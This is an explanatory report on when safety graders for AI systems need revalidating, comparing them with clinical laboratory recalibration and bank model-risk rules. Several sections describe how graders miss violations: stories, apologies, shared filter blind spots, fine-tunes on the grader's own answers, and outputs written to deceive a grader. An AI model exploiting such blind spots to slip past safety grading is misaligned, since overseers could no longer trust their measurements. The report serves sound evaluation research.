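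Researchers have measured such differences in real tests too. In one study cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, a positive result on an exercise test for coronary artery disease had a likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by one minus specificity) of 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure, so it was much stronger evidence of disease in the first group. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of a stomach infection, points out that researchers report varying specificity more often than varying sensitivity. Varying sensitivity may worry a safety tester more because it means missed violations.

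Graders seem to miss subtle violations more often than obvious ones. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses that a grader had already judged, and the 26 violations it had missed involved subtle forms of harm. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 of the responses were violations, so the grader missed about 13% of them. The paper gives the miss rate as 9.6% because it divides the 26 missed violations by all 270 responses.

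### Input filters and shared blind spots

An input filter checks prompts instead of responses and blocks those it classifies as harmful before they reach the tested model. If it blocks openly harmful requests but lets disguised ones through, it changes the mix of violations much as the output filter did.

An input filter can also change the grader's specificity. Graders sometimes flag acceptable answers to harmful questions because of the topic. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, describes such false alarms. An input filter replaces many of these answers with standard refusals, which are easy to grade. Suppose it leaves the same 60 violations as the output filter but raises specificity from 0.99 to 0.995. Correcting with the old error rates would then give a violation rate just below zero, although the true rate is 0.6%.

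Sensitivity falls furthest if the filter and the grader miss the same violations. Suppose the developer uses one model, with one prompt, as both output filter and grader. The filter removes the 180 violations that the model recognises, and the grader flags none of the 20 that remain. The grader's sensitivity is now zero, and the tested system gets a perfect score despite those 20 violations.

Choosing a different model for the filter helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of four safety graders, suggests that models often make the same ones. Each grader was much less accurate than usual on outputs that the other three had all got wrong.

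There is little direct evidence on how safeguards change a grader's error rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* didn't test any defences, but it mentions one that trains models to respond to unsafe requests with meaningless text, which might be even harder to grade. For *SARSteer*, people labelled 500 responses from five models, with and without the defence. The grader had missed 3 of 186 violations and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 acceptable responses. These counts combine both conditions, so they can't show whether the defence changed the error rates. *SARSteer* concludes that the grader's false alarms make the defence look less effective than it is. But if false alarms were more common without the defence, they could make it look more effective than it is.

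### Why an anchor set can't reveal the change

An anchor set misses the filter's effect for the same reason it missed the fine-tune's. It consists of old outputs, so as long as the reference labels stay the same, the grader's score on it can change only if the grader changes. Adding more old outputs doesn't help.

A tester might try to keep using the old labels by sorting them into types. After the filter, the grader flags about 10 blatant and 33 subtle violations. If people confirm those flags and sort them, the tester can divide each count by the old sensitivity for its type. Ten divided by 0.98 is about 10, and 33 divided by 0.66 is 50, which recovers the true total of 60. This works only if the grader still catches each type at the same rate as before. If the changed system also produces a new type of violation that the grader never flags, the estimate will miss those violations.

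The tester therefore needs a fresh sample of outputs from the current tested system, labelled by people. The sample must include outputs that the grader didn't flag, because any violations it missed are among them. For example, the 6,642 human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only responses that an initial grader had flagged as harmful, and people agreed with about 22% of those flags. These labels show how often the initial grader's flags were false alarms, but not how many violations it missed.

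*SARSteer* used a better sampling design. It sampled responses from every tested model with and without the defence, and the labellers didn't know which model had produced a response, whether the defence was on, or what the grader had decided. A tester could use the same design to find out whether a change in the tested system has affected the grader's error rates, by counting the errors separately for each condition.

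### A new base model

Developers regularly replace the model in a product with a newer one. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders trained on older models' answers could still grade those of newer models. They used Olympiad-style maths problems with known solutions. The older models, such as Gemma 2 9B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50%.

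Each grader had to pick the right answer from a pair by the same model, one right and one wrong. It scored a point only if it picked correctly when shown the pair in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The older and newer answers were to the same problems, none of which had appeared in the graders' training.

| Grader | Training on older answers | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
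|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Ministral 8B | Fine-tuned | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Fine-tuned | 71.4% | 65.2% |

The table shows one of three training methods that Singh and colleagues tried. With all three, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points on the newer answers. The untrained graders also did worse, so the newer answers were probably harder to grade. Perhaps a stronger model's wrong answers look more convincing.

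The grader's familiarity with the answers also mattered. When Singh and colleagues trained Mistral Small on newer answers instead, it scored 71.1% on those and 68.5% on the older ones. The drops were smaller on a second test, MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. No trained grader lost more than 1.8 points on it. Singh and colleagues suggest that a new model affects graders less on knowledge questions than on long chains of reasoning.

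Singh and colleagues measured only accuracy, but Fiedler measured sensitivity and specificity separately on engineering questions. If a wrong answer counts as a violation, Mistral Large had a sensitivity of 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.64 on Gemma 3 12B's. Its specificity was slightly higher on Gemma's answers, at 0.71 compared with 0.65 on Qwen's. Partly because of this, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 did not clearly differ between the two models. A safety tester who checked only that combined figure could have overlooked the 16-point drop in sensitivity.

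A safety grader's accuracy also depends on which model it grades. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested the HarmBench grader on responses to plain harmful requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. The grader was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's. Another grader had already flagged all of these responses, so they were probably harder to grade than average, and the low accuracy doesn't apply to safety tests in general. The gap between the two models is more informative because their responses were selected in the same way.

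In that audit, graders did slightly worse on smaller models' responses, but Singh and colleagues found that graders did worse on stronger models' answers. So a tester can't assume that a more capable model will be easier or harder to grade.

### A fine-tune on the grader's own style

Fine-tuning can change how a model writes, and that change may affect the grader's scores. The risk is greater when the training data come from the grader itself or a related model, as can happen when developers train a small model on a larger one's answers.

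Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The three models that wrote the answers then graded the copies by comparing them in pairs. If graders judged only quality, their grades wouldn't depend on which model had written a copy's training answers.

To measure favouritism, Li and colleagues compared the win rate a grader gave its own student with that student's average win rate across both graders. For example, if each grader gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other grader gives that student 40%, the average is 50%. The favouritism score is then 20%, because 60% is 20% higher than 50%. The table shows scores for copies of Mistral 7B trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers, with different graders and training methods.

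| Condition | Favouritism score |
|---|---|
| The grader wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the grader's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the grader wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but another series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The tested model learned from the grader's choices between two answers | 5.2% |
| The tested model saw four of the grader's answers in its prompt, with no training on them | −2.7% |

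Not all graders showed this bias. In the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the scores were close to zero for both student models. Where the bias occurred, it grew with the share of the grader's answers in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

Style explains part of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for one pair of graders fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The graders recognised their own students' answers no better than chance, so a tester can't find the problem by asking the grader whether it recognises an answer. A small classifier, however, picked the right student out of three 82% of the time.

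These graders chose the better of two answers rather than looking for violations, so their scores don't measure how much sensitivity to violations a grader would lose. Li and colleagues also found less favouritism on questions with a definite answer than on subjective ones, which suggests that a clear safety rule would reduce favouritism. But a tester whose grader comes from the GPT family should still check whether the tested system's latest fine-tune used answers from a GPT model. If it did, the grader might become more lenient with the system even if the system's behaviour hasn't improved.

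### A new system prompt or output style

A developer can change a system prompt in minutes, and even a change of tone can affect the grader. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by having a language model rewrite each of 100 human-labelled responses, half of them unsafe, as bullet points, a news report or a story. People then labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the graders' original verdicts, and agreed with the original human labels at least 99% of the time. Each cell in the table gives a grader's sensitivity, then its specificity.

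| Grader | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.86 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.90 | 0.48 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.96 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.96 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.82 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.94 |

Three of the four graders became more lenient when the response was a story, while Llama Guard became slightly stricter. With 50 violations in each style, a difference of 0.02 is a single response and may be due to chance. But HarmBench missed 12 more violations in the stories than in the originals, although the content was the same. If 2% of a storytelling chatbot's outputs were violations, correcting HarmBench's flagged rate with its original error rates would give a negative estimate of the violation rate.

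Bullet points made little difference to any of the graders, so not every change of format matters. Length may also matter less than testers fear, since Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of chatbot answers and the verdicts of their 21 graders. Those graders compared pairs of answers, though, and a safety grader reading one long response might still overlook a harmful passage in the middle.

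Safety graders may respond to phrases that are common in refusals and other safe answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this in *Safer or Luckier?* using apologies, citations and offers to help with something else. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they found that adding an apology to the start of a response could shift graders' preferences by up to 98%. A developer who tells a chatbot to be more apologetic could therefore lower the flagged rate without making its answers safer. Outputs written to deceive a grader can also greatly increase the number of violations it misses.

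### A new language or task

A new language changes the wording of every output, and the grader may have been trained on less text in that language. Validating the grader in the new language may not be enough. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) is a Chinese benchmark with 538 plain harmful questions and 8,877 versions rewritten with 21 attack methods. It compares graders' verdicts with reference labels only on the rewritten questions, and has no dedicated set of ordinary, harmless questions. Its error rates would apply to Chinese answers to disguised harmful requests. A tester grading a Chinese customer-service chatbot would need new labels, especially to measure false alarms on everyday questions.

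Changing the task can affect a grader's performance more than changing the tested model. When Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 graders by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. The two benchmarks also use different kinds of labels, so different outputs aren't the only cause of these shifts. A new task in a safety test often changes both the outputs and the labelling rule.

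A grader trained on one set of questions can be less accurate even on new questions of the same kind. Singh and colleagues tested their trained graders on new answers to maths problems, some from the training set and some unseen. Mistral Small scored up to 10 percentage points lower on the unseen problems. A tester who fine-tunes a grader on one set of attack prompts should therefore validate it on others.

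### When the old error rates carry over

Human labels are expensive, and sometimes a new sample would only confirm the old error rates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula remains valid when the grader's verdict depends only on whether an output is a violation. A grader that caught 90% of blatant violations and 90% of subtle ones would meet this condition. After the filter removed 140 blatant violations, the grader would still catch 54 of the remaining 60, a sensitivity of 0.90. The old rates would also hold if the grader were better at catching one type but the filter removed the same share of each.

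Medical researchers doubt that tests often meet such conditions. Usher-Smith and colleagues argue that sensitivity and specificity stay constant only in special cases, such as when everyone either has the disease or doesn't, with no borderline cases, and the chance of error is the same for both groups. Many safety rules do have borderline cases, so the same doubt applies to them. The requirement of no borderline cases is more likely to hold for a clear-cut rule, such as one against an agent deleting files without permission.

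There is some evidence that error rates can carry over to new models. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models graded one another's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. The graders recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In a safety test, these rates would be a specificity above 0.96 and a sensitivity below 0.25.

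AICET had human labels for the feedback from six of the models. It used five labelled sets to estimate each grader's error rates and correct the results. The largest error after correction was 1.2%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote of all 14 graders. So even poor graders can give accurate results after correction if their errors are stable from one tested model to the next. But all the models did the same narrow task, and labelling the five sets took about 200 hours.

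Llama Guard's results in the restyling experiment also support the opposing case, at least for sensitivity. It missed two of the 50 violations in the originals and one or two in each of the other styles. Its specificity was less stable, falling from 0.88 to 0.82 on the stories.

That could matter more than it seems. Fiedler derives the error that results from correcting one model's score with another model's error rates. Rewritten for violations, it is:

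error in the corrected rate = [true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

In the 10,000-output example, where the true rate is 2%, a fall of 0.10 in sensitivity lowers the corrected rate by about 0.2 percentage points. A fall of 0.01 in specificity raises it by 1.1 points, because specificity applies to the 98% of outputs that are acceptable. When violations are rare, a tester who wants to keep using the old error rates therefore needs much stronger evidence of stable specificity than of stable sensitivity.

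Fiedler's results on maths questions show that a small difference in a grader's error rates can distort a comparison between two models. The grader, Gemma 4 31B, caught 76% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 75% of Qwen's. It accepted 88% of Gemma 3's right answers and 92% of Qwen's. Its combined score (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen, a difference that chance could explain. Even so, when both models' results were corrected using the grader's error rates on Qwen, Gemma 3 appeared 5.7 percentage points less accurate than Qwen, when it was actually 0.3 points more accurate. Most of this error came from the four-point difference in accepted right answers.

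To show that the old error rates still hold, a tester could first compare the grader's errors across types of output in the original validation sample. If the grader catches blatant and subtle violations equally well, in every style and language in the sample, a change in the mix shouldn't matter. This takes little work because the labels already exist, but it can't cover types of output that the old system never produced.

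A more direct check is to have the same people label outputs from the old and new systems under the same rule, without knowing which system produced them. The tester then compares the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately and estimates the uncertainty in each difference. Fiedler recommends a similar check on the combined score, and warns that a confidence interval containing zero is necessary but doesn't prove that the error rates are the same. With few labels, the interval may contain both zero and a difference large enough to overturn the safety conclusion. The old rates are safe to reuse only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

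## How clinical laboratories decide when to recalibrate

Clinical laboratories also have to decide whether old evidence about a measurement still holds. A hospital laboratory may run the same blood test on hundreds of patients a day, using chemicals that arrive in batches and an analyser that sometimes needs repair. Checking every result with a second method would cost too much. US regulations instead set a minimum schedule of checks and list the events that require an earlier check.

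### Three checks on one blood test

Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, so a high level suggests a kidney problem. To measure it, an analyser mixes a patient's serum (the liquid part of clotted blood) with a reagent, a chemical that reacts with creatinine. The analyser measures the strength of the reaction and must convert this signal into a concentration.

Calibration establishes how to convert an instrument's signal into a concentration. Suppose a technician runs a solution known to contain 200 micromoles of creatinine per litre (µmol/L) and gets a signal of 0.40. If the signal is proportional to the concentration, each 0.01 corresponds to 5 µmol/L, and a patient whose serum gives a signal of 0.15 has a creatinine level of 75 µmol/L.

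Calibration verification tests the conversion without changing it. The technician runs materials of known concentration in the same way as patient samples, according to *Calibration and Calibration Verification*, a brochure from CMS, the federal agency that oversees US laboratories. If the instrument reads 452 µmol/L for a material containing 450, the calibration is probably still good. If it reads 520, the laboratory has to calibrate again. Revalidating a grader corresponds to calibration verification, and recalibrating it corresponds to calibration.

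Daily quality control checks for sudden changes and takes fewer resources. The technician tests control materials, manufactured samples with stable contents, and compares the results with earlier ones. One common rule is to raise an alarm when a control result is more than three standard deviations from its usual average. If a control usually averages 135 µmol/L with a standard deviation of 3, any result below 126 or above 144 would raise the alarm.

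### What the US rule requires

The federal regulation 42 CFR 493.1255 requires laboratories to calibrate at least as often as the manufacturer recommends, and again whenever calibration verification fails. It applies to most laboratory tests, but not to the simple ones that regulators class as "waived".

Before verifying a calibration, the laboratory decides how many materials to run and how far their results may deviate. The materials must include a minimal or zero value, a middle value and one near the top of the range the laboratory reports. A laboratory that reports creatinine from 10 to 900 µmol/L might use materials at 10, 450 and 900. Three levels are necessary because a calibration can be accurate in the middle of the range and wrong at one end.

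The laboratory must verify the calibration at least once every six months, and also whenever one of four events occurs.

| Event in the rule | Example for creatinine |
|---|---|
| A complete change of reagents, unless the laboratory can show that the new lot makes no difference | The laboratory opens a batch with a new lot number |
| Major preventive maintenance, or replacement of a critical part that may influence results | An engineer replaces the lamp that the analyser uses to measure the reaction |
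| Controls show an unusual trend or shift, or fall outside their limits, and other attempts to find and fix the problem fail | A control reads high all week, and opening a fresh vial doesn't help |
| The laboratory's own schedule requires more frequent verification | The laboratory verifies every three months because results have been unstable |

A laboratory doesn't have to verify an analyser's calibration straight after a strange control result, because it may first look for a simpler explanation. But if it sends the analyser to the manufacturer for repair, CMS requires it to verify the calibration before reporting any more patient results.

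Under one exception to the six-month requirement, a laboratory with an automated chemistry analyser can use routine quality control instead. It must test low, middle and high controls more than once each day, the results must be acceptable, and the controls must be traceable to national reference materials. Many laboratories could use this exception for creatinine, but they would then depend on control materials behaving like patient samples, which they don't always do.

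### Who has to show that a new lot is harmless

A reagent lot is a batch that the manufacturer makes under uniform conditions. A laboratory can skip verification after changing lots only if it can demonstrate that the change doesn't affect the range it uses to report patient results and doesn't adversely affect control values. Without data to demonstrate this, the laboratory has to verify, even if nobody has shown that the new lot is faulty. Under federal guidance, inspectors should ask for the data behind any decision to skip verification.

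According to Füzéry's training lecture *Managing Reagent Lot to Lot Variability*, the College of American Pathologists expects laboratories to check each new lot or shipment of reagent against the old reagent or a suitable reference material. They must do this before or when they start using the new reagent. Checking each shipment makes sense because heat or rough handling in transit can spoil part of a lot that was fine when it left the factory.

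If testers applied the same burden of proof to grader updates, seeing no sign of a problem would no longer be enough to keep using the old error rates. They would need evidence that the update hadn't changed those rates.

### Comparing two lots on patient samples

The most direct way to check a new reagent lot is to test the same patient samples with both the old lot and the new one. Algeciras-Schimnich, in *Tackling Reagent Lot-to-Lot Verification in the Clinical Laboratory*, reports that some laboratories test three or four samples and others as many as 40. There is no universal standard for how large a difference between the two results is acceptable.

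Some laboratories save work by using a test's history. Füzéry describes a scheme that Martindale and colleagues published in 2006. If patient results for a test have shifted a lot between lots in the past, the laboratory compares 10 patient samples at every lot change. If a test has rarely shifted, it compares patient samples only when the controls break a rule or show a persistent shift within 48 hours. For tests with very unstable ingredients or too little leftover blood, it runs only controls.

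CLSI, which writes standards for clinical laboratories, publishes a more formal protocol called EP26. Its second edition, *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change* (Johansen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022), divides the work into two stages. The laboratory does the first stage once for each test. It chooses a critical difference, meaning the smallest shift between lots that would matter medically, and a target probability of detecting such a shift. It also needs to know how much the test's results vary at random. Tables then give the number of samples and a rejection limit for the average difference. In the second stage, which the laboratory repeats for every new lot, a technician runs that number of samples with both the current and new lots and compares the average difference with the limit.

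Suppose repeated creatinine measurements have a standard deviation of 3 µmol/L, and the laboratory director chooses a critical difference of 9 µmol/L and wants at least a 90% chance of detecting it. For a critical difference three times the standard deviation, an example by Johansen and colleagues gives three patient samples and a rejection limit of 0.6 times the critical difference, or 5.4 µmol/L. The limit has to be lower than the critical difference. If the limit were 9 µmol/L, a new lot with a true shift of exactly 9 µmol/L would pass half the time, because random error is as likely to lower the average as to raise it.

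When all the random variation occurs between repeated measurements in the same run, this formula reproduces the figures in the tables:

chance of rejecting the lot = Φ[(critical difference − rejection limit) / (*s* × √(2/*N*))]

Here *s* is the standard deviation of one measurement, *N* is the number of samples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The 2 appears because each difference combines the random errors of two measurements. In the example, the average difference has a standard deviation of 2.45 µmol/L. The gap between 9 and 5.4 is 3.6, or 1.47 standard deviations, which gives a 93% chance of rejecting the lot. A lot with no shift would fail about 3% of the time.

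Detecting smaller shifts takes more samples. If the director lowered the critical difference to 4.5 µmol/L, the laboratory would need 10 samples for a 91% chance of detecting a shift of that size.

In *Research and discussion on the evaluation scheme of reagent lot-to-lot differences* (2020), Tao, Zhang and colleagues applied the first edition of EP26 to 16 blood tests, including tests for hormones and tumour markers. Their laboratory had used five patient samples for every test and accepted a new lot if at least four were within a fixed limit. Under EP26, the tests needed between 3 and 12 samples each, and six needed more than five. The choice of samples was also a problem, because only 62 of 245 comparisons from 2019 were at concentrations where the result would affect a medical decision.

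The old and new schemes agreed in all 32 cases that Tao and colleagues could compare, but every lot passed, so the comparison can't show which scheme is better at catching a bad lot. They also calculated the critical difference from each test's random variation instead of from medical harm, which gives noisier tests wider limits. For low levels of the hormone progesterone, the new limit was more than twice the old one. A safety tester who based the tolerance on a grader's usual variability would make the same mistake.

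### Why control materials can mislead

Manufacturers process control materials to keep them stable, so the materials differ from fresh patient serum in more than creatinine content. These other differences can change how a reagent reacts, which laboratory scientists call a matrix effect. A new reagent lot can therefore shift the control results without shifting patients' results, or the reverse.

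*Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a case at a hospital laboratory in Nanjing in November 2017. A technician started using a new lot of creatinine reagent without checking it first. The controls were normal, but several patients' results didn't fit their symptoms or earlier tests. The team then ran 20 patient samples and two controls with both lots.

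| Sample | Old lot (µmol/L) | New lot (µmol/L) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower control | 135.0 | 134.6 |
| Higher control | 449.5 | 445.0 |
| Patient with the lowest level | 43.5 | 94.8 |
| Patient close to the lower control | 132.1 | 237.3 |
| Patient with the highest level | 887.9 | 892.1 |

On average, the new lot's results were 34% higher, and 10 of the 20 patients' results changed by more than the allowed 12%. Concentration alone doesn't explain why the controls didn't show this, because a patient sample with almost the same creatinine level as the lower control rose by 80%. The team recalibrated the analyser for each lot, but the difference remained. They traced the fault to one of the reagent's two components by swapping each separately. They caught the error before sending out any reports, and retested all 360 patients with the old lot.

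The laboratory's usual comparison of five patient samples would probably have caught the fault if the technician had done it. The new lot would have failed about 85% of the time with five samples drawn at random from the 20. But all seven samples above 350 µmol/L changed by less than 12%, so the lot would have passed if all five had come from that group. This is a good reason to test samples at low, middle and high concentrations.

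Smaller mismatches are common. Miller, Erek and colleagues, in *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* (2011), analysed 1,483 comparisons between a control and patient samples across 661 lot changes. In 41% of the comparisons, the control shifted by a significantly different amount from the patient samples. The figure was still 38% when the control moved by less than one standard deviation. Many of these differences may have been too small to matter medically, but they show that a steady control is weak evidence of steady patient results.

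Controls can also cause false alarms. *A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology* describes 88 lot changes. In 22 of them, control results moved more than three standard deviations from their average, which could lead a laboratory to reject valid results. CLSI's procedure therefore gives priority to patient samples. Under the flowchart in its *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change Implementation Guide*, a laboratory can accept the new lot and update its control targets if patient results agree between lots.

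### Small shifts that add up

EP26 compares each new lot with the one before it, so a series of small shifts in the same direction can pass. Suppose six successive creatinine lots each raise results by 2 µmol/L. With three samples and a rejection limit of 5.4 µmol/L, each lot has about a 92% chance of passing, and all six pass about 59% of the time. Results would then be 12 µmol/L too high, even though the laboratory director had decided that a shift of 9 µmol/L was too much.

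The Mayo Clinic had a similar problem with a test for IGF-1, a hormone that doctors measure to detect excess growth hormone. Over two to three years, doctors increasingly reported high results in patients with no signs of that condition. As Füzéry recounts, Algeciras-Schimnich and colleagues reviewed five years of lot comparisons and found that all had been acceptable. Yet the share of patients above the normal range had grown, and the share below it had shrunk.

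Westgard (2013), in *Could your laboratory catch this error?*, reports Mayo's estimate that testing 1,000 patients a month could have produced about 50 false positives a month. The University of Virginia had similar problems with the same test. Algeciras-Schimnich and colleagues estimated that detecting the problem through a comparison would have taken hundreds of patient samples, which is impractical even for a large laboratory. In *Evaluation of variables influencing the measurement of insulin-like growth factor-1*, a separate review of 2,747 patients tested between 2007 and 2010, Bancos, Algeciras-Schimnich and colleagues judged that 117 had falsely high results.

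Laboratories can look for slow drift by tracking the average or median of all patients' results. In Nanjing, the daily median stayed between 61 and 70 µmol/L for a month, then jumped to 102 with the new lot. But this method finds a problem only after the laboratory starts using the reagent. Bennett (2013), in *Twenty-Eight Grams of Prevention Is Worth a Half Kilogram of Cure*, recalls a doctor who kept noticing drift in his laboratory's calcium test. The laboratory set up a weekly report of patient medians to catch drift before she did. A few weeks later, she phoned about another shift hours before the report confirmed it.

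Bennett also suggests that laboratories pool their lot comparisons, so that each tests only a few samples but together they can detect smaller shifts. A Norwegian programme with 27 laboratories has tried this, according to *QC practices that prevent inaccurate results from reagent lot variances*, an article in the trade magazine MLO. Safety testers who use the same hosted grader could pool human labels in a similar way, provided they also use the same grader prompt and labelling rule and test similar systems.

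Graders can drift in the same way if testers accept each new version because it mostly agrees with the previous one. Five updates that each lowered sensitivity by 0.02 would reduce it from 0.90 to 0.80. Testers can avoid this by comparing every new version with the human labels in an anchor set instead of with the previous grader's verdicts. This is easier for them than for laboratories, because stored text doesn't spoil as blood does.

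### How far the comparison with graders holds

Most parts of the laboratory system have a counterpart in safety testing.

| Clinical laboratory | Safety test |
|---|---|
| Amount of creatinine in a sample | Whether an output is a violation |
| Reagent lot | Grader version |
| Low, middle and high materials | Labelled outputs that are clearly acceptable, borderline and blatantly violating |
| Control material | Anchor set |
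| Patient samples run with both lots | A fresh sample graded by both versions |
| Replacement of a critical part | A new answer parser or new evaluation software |
| Critical difference | Tolerance |

An anchor set, like a control material, can give normal results while errors increase on the samples that matter. Tao and colleagues warn that a supplier may optimise its control material to perform correctly with each new reagent lot. A grader trained on the anchor set would have the same advantage.

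The requirement for low, middle and high materials is also useful for graders. If 2% of outputs are violations, a random sample of 100 would contain only about two, and perhaps no borderline cases. Testers can see where a new version of a grader behaves differently by choosing some clear non-violations, borderline cases and clear violations. They still need a random sample to estimate overall error rates, because those rates depend on how often each kind of output occurs.

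EP26's small sample sizes don't apply to most graders. The protocol is for tests that report a quantity or convert one into a positive or negative result at a cut-off. Johansen and colleagues say it isn't intended for tests that report only a category. Three samples may be enough to detect a shift of a few µmol/L in creatinine, but three verdicts would reveal very little about a grader's sensitivity.

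Grader versions also differ from reagent lots in that a reagent manufacturer tries to make every lot behave like the last, while an AI company releases a new model because it behaves differently. EP26 excludes tests in which laboratories expect patient results to shift with each new lot, such as prothrombin time, which measures how fast blood clots. Laboratories already have procedures to account for these shifts. A grader upgrade is more like these tests, so the tester should expect the error rates to change and measure the new ones, instead of running a small check to see whether the two versions agree.

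Editing a grader's prompt is more like modifying the test. Under a related rule in the eCFR, a laboratory that modifies an approved test must establish the test's accuracy, precision and other properties before reporting patient results. Verifying the test every six months isn't enough. By the same reasoning, a tester who rewrites the grading criteria should validate the grader again before publishing its results.

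The comparison is weakest when the tested system changes. A chatbot's violations can take new forms whenever its developer updates it, while creatinine is always the same molecule. Laboratory medians are also easier to interpret because the patient population is stable. The jump from about 66 to 102 µmol/L in Nanjing pointed to the reagent because the hospital's patients were unlikely to have changed so much overnight. A sudden change in a chatbot's flagged rate could come from the grader or the chatbot.

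All four events in the US rule concern the laboratory's own reagents, equipment, controls or schedule, not changes in the patients. A tester who copied the rule would revalidate after replacing the grader, but not after the developer added the output filter that lowered the grader's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.71. A six-monthly check on an anchor set would also miss that drop. A rule for graders therefore also needs to require a check on a fresh sample whenever the tested system changes.

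## How banks decide when to revalidate a model

A bank's model can go wrong even if nobody changes it. For example, a bank may estimate each applicant's chance of default from records of past borrowers. Those estimates become too low if unemployment rises or the bank starts lending to riskier customers. Bank regulators therefore ask banks to watch for changes in customers and markets as well as in the model itself, whereas the laboratory rule doesn't require laboratories to watch for changes in their patients.

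For fifteen years, US regulators expected banks to review every model at least once a year. They dropped that expectation in April 2026 and now let each bank decide how often to review its models. The UK regulator doesn't set an interval either, but it expects banks to rank their models by risk and use the ranking to decide how often to review each one.

### Validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis

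The Federal Reserve is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value investments and to work out how much capital they need.

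Validation means checking that a model performs as expected in its intended use. The regulators divided it into three parts. One is evaluating conceptual soundness, which means reviewing the model's design, assumptions and data, for instance by checking whether the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's own customers. Another is ongoing monitoring, which means checking whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. Monitoring includes benchmarking, which compares the model's estimates with those of another model.

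Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened later. Suppose a model estimates that a bank's daily trading loss will exceed $10 million on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, the bank would expect two or three losses of that size. If it had ten, the model would almost certainly be underestimating the risk. The regulators also told banks to check whether large losses cluster together, because a model can correctly estimate the number of large losses in a year and still adjust too slowly when market conditions change.

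For a grader, outcomes analysis corresponds to revalidation, with human labels taking the place of the trading losses.

### The 2011 guidance

In the yearly review, a bank had to determine whether each model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. The review could be short, since the bank could simply confirm the earlier work. The regulators called it "generally good practice" to repeat the full validation at a fixed interval, but didn't specify the length. They also expected banks to validate material changes to a model before using the new version, without defining how large a change counted as material.

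Federal Reserve and OCC guidance from 2011 includes two other checks that are useful for graders. One is to track overrides, the cases in which a person reverses or ignores the model's output, such as when a loan officer approves an applicant the model rejected. The regulators asked banks to record the reasons for overrides and find out how the overridden decisions turned out. If people override a model often, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revising.

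The other check is parallel outcomes analysis, or parallel testing. The bank runs the old and adjusted models on the same cases and compares both sets of predictions with the actual outcomes. Suppose the old model predicts 300 defaults, the adjusted one predicts 240, and 310 borrowers default. The adjusted model is worse, so the bank should probably change it further before replacing the old one.

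The regulators wanted people with no stake in the result to validate the model, or at least to review the validation critically. They warned that users are less likely to challenge a model when its output benefits them, and may conclude from favourable results that the model is sound. An AI developer has the same incentive not to challenge a grader that reports fewer violations. In the 10,000-output example, a developer hoping to release the fine-tuned system would have had little reason to question the false improvement.

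### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew the 2011 guidance. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), does not include the yearly review or full validation at a fixed interval. How often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much the model changes, the limits of the data and "other practical constraints". The new guidance still covers monitoring and outcomes analysis but doesn't mention overrides or parallel testing.

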